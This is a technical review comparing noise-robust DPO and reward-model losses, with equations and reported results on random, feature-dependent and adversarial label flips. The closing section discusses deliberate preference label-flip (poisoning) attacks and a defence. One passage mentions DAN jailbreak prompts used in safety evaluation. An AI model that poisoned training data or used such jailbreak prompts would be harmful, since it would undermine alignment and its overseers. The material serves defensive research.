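Noise-robust preference losses work well when the label errors match the loss's assumptions. The best one recovered almost everything that plain DPO lost to random flips at a known rate, although only on an easy task. When the flips depend on a feature of the text, losses that assume one noise rate for every pair hardly improve the policy's rankings. Estimating a separate error rate for each pair helps much more, but so far mainly on noise that the method's designers created. On preference data with no added flips, win-rate gains range from zero to about five points.

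### Adding or subtracting the reversed label

Let L be DPO's loss on a pair as labeled, and L′ its loss with the two responses swapped. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

(1 − ε) · L + ε · L′.

This is label smoothing for preference pairs. At ε = 0.2, the loss on a pair is lowest when the policy gives the chosen response an 80% chance of being preferred, which means a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39. Above that margin, the loss rises, so training pushes the margin back down.

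Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed label instead:

[(1 − ε) · L − ε · L′] / (1 − 2ε).

At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the corrected DPO loss gives the observed preference a weight of 1.33 and the reversed preference a weight of −0.33. It applies the unbiased correction for noisy binary labels to preference pairs, so its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct labels.

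The two methods change a pair's pull, σ(−m), in opposite directions. Conservative DPO subtracts ε from it, and robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, this gives:

| Margin on the pair | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

Robust DPO pulls harder toward every label, including the flipped ones, but it still helps because correct labels outnumber flipped ones. Among similar pairs with 20% flipped, the extra pull of 0.33 averages 0.8 × 0.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.2 toward the better response, which exactly offsets the pull lost to the flips. The margin can then keep growing as it would with clean labels.

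In the same group, plain DPO settles at a margin of 1.39, but conservative DPO settles at only 0.75 because its smoothing adds to the noise already in the labels. Conservative DPO reaches its target of 1.39 only if the labels are clean or the policy fits each label separately. When the policy fits each label separately, that target limits how confidently it can memorize a wrong one. Robust DPO has no such limit because its pull never falls below 0.33 at this noise rate, so a policy that can fit each label separately could keep lowering the loss by memorizing errors.

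With unlimited data and random flips below 50%, plain, conservative and robust DPO all rank the responses correctly. They differ in how far they move the policy, and at the start of training their gradients differ only in size. At 40% noise, robust DPO's initial gradients are five times as large as plain DPO's, and conservative DPO's are one fifth as large. Some of the difference in their results could therefore come from the effective learning rate, although many optimizers rescale gradients, which removes much of this effect.

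### What the guarantee covers

Chowdhury and colleagues prove their main result for policies whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of d fixed features. With n pairs, the error in the learned weights is very likely to be at most on the order of

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n).

The gap in average reward between the learned policy and the best one shrinks at the same rate if the starting model's responses vary enough along every feature. Guaranteeing the same gap as with clean labels therefore takes the usual 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, even with the correction.

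For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that doesn't vanish as data grows. The theorem also doesn't cover plain DPO on flipped labels, so it doesn't prove that robust DPO is the better choice.

The guarantee assumes that the noise rate is known. The Bradley–Terry model shows what happens when it isn't. Suppose 75% of people prefer response A and 20% of the labels are then flipped at random. With clean labels, the best-fitting margin is 1.10. These are the margins that the two losses aim for under different assumed rates:

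| Assumed noise rate | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 1.95 |
| 35% | 0.18 | no limit |

If the assumed noise rate is too low, robust DPO's margins are too small, though still better than plain DPO's. If it is too high, the policy becomes overconfident, and at assumed rates of 35% or more the margin grows until training stops. The margin favors response A in every row, so a moderate error in the assumed rate mostly affects how far the policy moves.

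### Results for robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO on film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, learned to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier acted as the gold reward model, and the researchers dropped pairs that it scored almost equally. They then flipped 40% of the 10,000 training pairs at random. These are the classifier's average scores for the policies' reviews:

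| Training | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Robust DPO matched training on clean labels, while conservative DPO did slightly worse than plain DPO. But the conservative loss beat the plain one when the researchers trained a reward model on the flipped pairs and then a policy with PPO. The plain loss scored 0.78, the conservative one 0.87 and the robust one 0.94. The label smoothing in the conservative loss may therefore be more useful for reward models than for DPO. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* also found that smoothing improved reward models trained on noisy preferences.

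The conditions in this experiment were close to ideal for robust DPO because the label flips were random, the loss used the true flip rate, and the task needed little more than telling positive reviews from negative ones.

The second test used HH-RLHF without added flips. Here the true noise rate was unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed rates from 10% to 40% and chose 10%, which worked best. The table shows how much each method improved the win rate over the starting model, with the dataset's chosen responses as the opponent:

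| Policy model | Judge | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion weights | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | GPT-4 | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

The gain over plain DPO is much smaller than in the film-review test, but it is better evidence about real annotation errors. It may still be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the 10% rate by testing robust DPO on part of the test set, then gave conservative DPO the same value. The best setting was well below the 25% noise rate that other work suggests for HH-RLHF, so it is safer to tune ε than to treat it as an estimate of the noise.

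### Losses that need no noise rate

Some losses don't require an estimate of the noise rate. Instead, they give less weight to labels that the policy strongly contradicts, whereas plain DPO gives those labels more weight.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) multiplies DPO's pull by 1 + ασ(m), where a higher α makes the method more cautious, and rescales the result so that it never exceeds 1. This adds α times the pull of absolute error to the pull of cross-entropy, as symmetric cross-entropy does for classification. In the earlier example with 10% of labels flipped and a margin of 2, the flipped pairs' share of the total pull falls from 45% under plain DPO to 18% with α = 6.

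ROPO also filters the data, alternating between training the policy and discarding the pairs with the highest loss. It samples new responses to make up for the discarded prompts. Liang and colleagues argue that filtering by loss works poorly with plain DPO. For example, if 60% of people prefer the better response and 30% of labels are flipped, the policy's predictions must be within four percentage points of their final values before correct labels are sure to have a lower loss than flipped ones. A policy midway through training is unlikely to be that close.

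The ROPO experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B on the preference datasets UltraFeedback, TL;DR and Alpaca Comparison. Randomly flipping up to 40% of the labels lowered the win rate by no more than 4%. The drop is usually much larger with plain DPO, but ROPO's result reflects the combined effect of its loss function, filter and new responses.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) goes further with Hölder-DPO, which multiplies DPO's pull by σ(m)^γ, the policy's probability for the given label raised to the power γ. In the same example, with γ = 2, the flipped pairs have only 1.5% of the total pull. As the policy's disagreement with a label grows, the label's pull shrinks to zero. Under plain DPO it approaches 1, and with ε = 0.2 it approaches 0.8 under conservative DPO and 1.33 under robust DPO.

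Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier method makes a flipped label's influence vanish, including Dr. DPO, introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024). This looks doubtful for Dr. DPO. Its loss is −β′ times the logarithm of the average of σ(m)^(1/β′) over many pairs. The gradient weights each pair in proportion to σ(m)^(1/β′) · σ(−m), which is Hölder-DPO's weighting with γ = 1/β′. The claim holds only if the average covers one pair at a time, because the loss then reduces to plain DPO.

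Hölder-DPO can also estimate the noise rate and flag likely errors without any clean labels. It assumes that a model trained on clean data would give flipped labels almost no probability, which is reasonable when one response is plainly bad. But if people split 60 to 40 on a pair, a mistaken vote for the less popular response looks the same as a sincere one, so the method can't separate errors from differences in taste. Fujisawa and colleagues report that it found substantial noise in HH-RLHF and that removing the flagged pairs improved the results of several training methods. This suggests that the flagged pairs were unhelpful for training, though some may have been labeled correctly.

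### A separate error rate for each pair

None of these losses is designed for errors that fall mostly on one kind of pair, such as long ones. A single noise rate can't show which kinds of pairs have more errors, and corrections that used a single rate failed on wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning for a similar reason.

Flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO, which Xu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, estimates a flip probability εₓ for each pair. If p is the policy's probability that the chosen response is truly better, the loss is

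−log[(1 − εₓ) · p + εₓ · (1 − p)].

This is forward correction with a separate flip rate for each pair. At the start of training, when p is 0.5, it multiplies a pair's gradient by 1 − 2εₓ, where εₓ is the pair's estimated flip probability. A pair with an εₓ of 10% keeps 80% of its gradient, and one at 50% has no gradient. At 90%, the gradient is −80% of the original, so the policy learns the opposite of the label.

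A small logistic model estimates εₓ from the two responses' lengths, predictability and implicit rewards. After a warm-up period, training alternates between updating this model and updating the policy.

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on the feature-dependent flips described earlier. These are the results for Pythia-1B with 40% of the labels flipped, using the same measures:

| Method | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
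|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| Conservative DPO | 53.9% | 67.1% | 60.9% | 49.1% |
| Robust DPO | 47.7% | 57.8% | 56.8% | 54.1% |
| ROPO | 54.1% | 67.3% | 62.0% | 49.2% |
| FA-DPO | 70.8% | 69.8% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

On HH_Golden, a policy that misranked the kind of pair whose labels were flipped would be about 60% accurate. Every method except FA-DPO scored within four points of that, so they barely corrected the rankings. FA-DPO was almost as accurate as with no flipped labels.

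The win rates on HH_Golden are harder to interpret. Conservative DPO, robust DPO and ROPO all beat plain DPO by more than 20 points without ranking pairs much better. Conservative and robust DPO change a pair's influence on training in opposite directions, so correcting the noise probably doesn't explain both gains.

FA-DPO also did best with larger models. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, it raised the win rate over plain DPO's from 56.1% to 68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 35.4% to 59.0% for Mistral-7B. ROPO's win rate with Llama fell from 62.8% with 20% of labels flipped to 50.3% with 40% flipped, a much steeper decline than Liang and colleagues found with random flips.

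These tests suited FA-DPO because Xu and colleagues chose which pairs to flip using a logistic model with the same form and features as FA-DPO's own. In a harder test, they gave FA-DPO only the lengths, but the lengths also helped determine the flips. Real annotators may make mistakes for reasons that none of these features capture, such as not knowing the subject.

The warm-up period was also essential. On HH_Golden with 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with it and 77–85% without it, compared with 83.5% for plain DPO. If the initial estimates of the flip probabilities are poor, the method may rank pairs no better than ordinary training does.

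Like Hölder-DPO, FA-DPO can't separate mistakes from differences in taste. If people sincerely prefer short answers to a certain kind of question, FA-DPO might treat their choices as errors and reverse them. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy is right if the flip probabilities are right, and that training finds the right flip probabilities if the policy is already right. Neither proof covers the case where both start out wrong.

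On UltraFeedback with its original labels, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) raised ranking accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%. But the win rates of plain, conservative, robust and flipping-aware DPO and of ROPO were all between 65.6% and 67.0%, so better rankings brought no visible improvement in the responses. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, and gains could be larger on human choices.

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) handles biased preferences by first training a reward model and then training the policy to match that model's margins, instead of fitting the labels directly. This did about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better than both DPO and IPO on biased data. The best results came from a cautious version with an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model.

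### Adding a few clean labels

A small set of checked labels gives a method something to compare the noisy ones with. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use such a set to train reward models. Their method works with single responses labeled good or bad, like the ratings that users give a chatbot's answers, instead of pairs. It has four steps:

1. A small network estimates two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that a good response gets the label "bad", and ν, the chance of the opposite mistake.
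2. Each observed label r, which is 1 or 0, becomes an estimate of the true label, (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).
3. The method compares the noisy set, with these estimates, to the clean set. It finds the cheapest way to match responses across the two sets, where a match costs more if the texts or the labels differ, and adjusts the error rates to lower the total cost.
4. The reward model trains on the noisy labels with an unbiased loss that uses the estimated rates.

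Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and made the chance of an error in the rest depend on each response's score under another reward model. They compared CleanRM with ordinary training and 20 other methods, eight of which also used the clean labels. The table gives R² on clean test labels for the main comparisons. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average label scores 0.

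| Method | Uses clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Forward correction | No | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with one rate for all responses | No | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The separate error rates account for most of CleanRM's advantage. With a single rate, the unbiased loss did only slightly better than forward correction. SelectiveRM, an earlier method from the same team, came close to the best competing method without clean labels, so they were not essential for a large gain.

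CleanRM had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, but not the lowest average absolute error. On HelpSteer, its predictions were off by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.076 for the best method on that measure. So it seems to avoid very large mistakes better than small ones.

The comparison leaves out a reward model trained only on the clean 5%. All the reward models started from one already trained on preferences, so training on a few thousand clean labels alone might have worked well.

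Pan and colleagues then trained two policies with GRPO, using reward models trained on the noisy PKU-SafeRLHF labels. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, classified the policies' responses to harmful requests, and the safety score is the percentage of responses it classified as safe. The requests came from HarmBench, the toxicity part of FFT, and DAN, a collection of prompts that users wrote to get around safety training.

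| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 66.5 | 28.7 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, SelectiveRM | 72.7 | 43.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, TrainRef | 74.9 | 44.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, CleanRM | 79.4 | 51.5 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | 52.2 | 39.9 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SelectiveRM | 64.8 | 54.4 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TrainRef | 66.7 | 55.9 | 54.0 |
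| Llama-3.1-8B, CleanRM | 69.6 | 58.2 | 57.5 |

CleanRM's policies scored 11 to 23 points higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model, and 2 to 7 points higher than TrainRef's. In all six comparisons, the methods ranked in the same order as they did by R² on PKU-SafeRLHF, which is good evidence that better reward models led to higher-scoring policies here. But the judge counted every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 100, and the researchers didn't measure helpfulness. The comparisons also don't include a policy trained on a clean reward model, so the results don't show how much of the damage from label noise remained.

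In further tests at noise rates of 5% to 20%, CleanRM needed few clean labels. On UltraFeedback with 20% noise, R² stayed above 0.47 with a fifth of the usual clean set (about 1% of the training data). These errors were again simulated, and CleanRM has not yet shown the same benefit on human mistakes or on the preference pairs that most chatbot developers collect.

### Deliberately flipped preferences

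Guarantees for random flips don't apply when someone chooses which labels to reverse. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, prove a limited guarantee for this case. Their method calculates how much each pair could affect training if its label were wrong, which depends only on how different the two responses' features are. It then removes or downweights the K pairs with the largest possible effect, without trying to identify the false labels. For any choice of up to K flips, the trained policy stays within a fixed distance of the one that plain DPO would learn from clean data, however long training lasts. The proof requires a simple policy with fixed features, a correct upper limit on the number of flips, and training that stays within a bounded region. The guarantee is also meaningful only when flips are rare. If all pairs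 have the same possible effect and K is 1% of the data, the bound allows a gradient error of up to 6% of the gradient's largest possible size at the start of training. When K is 20%, the allowed error exceeds that largest size, so the bound is no longer informative. Removing pairs also discards useful data even if nobody has tampered with it, because the pairs with the most different responses are often the most informative.
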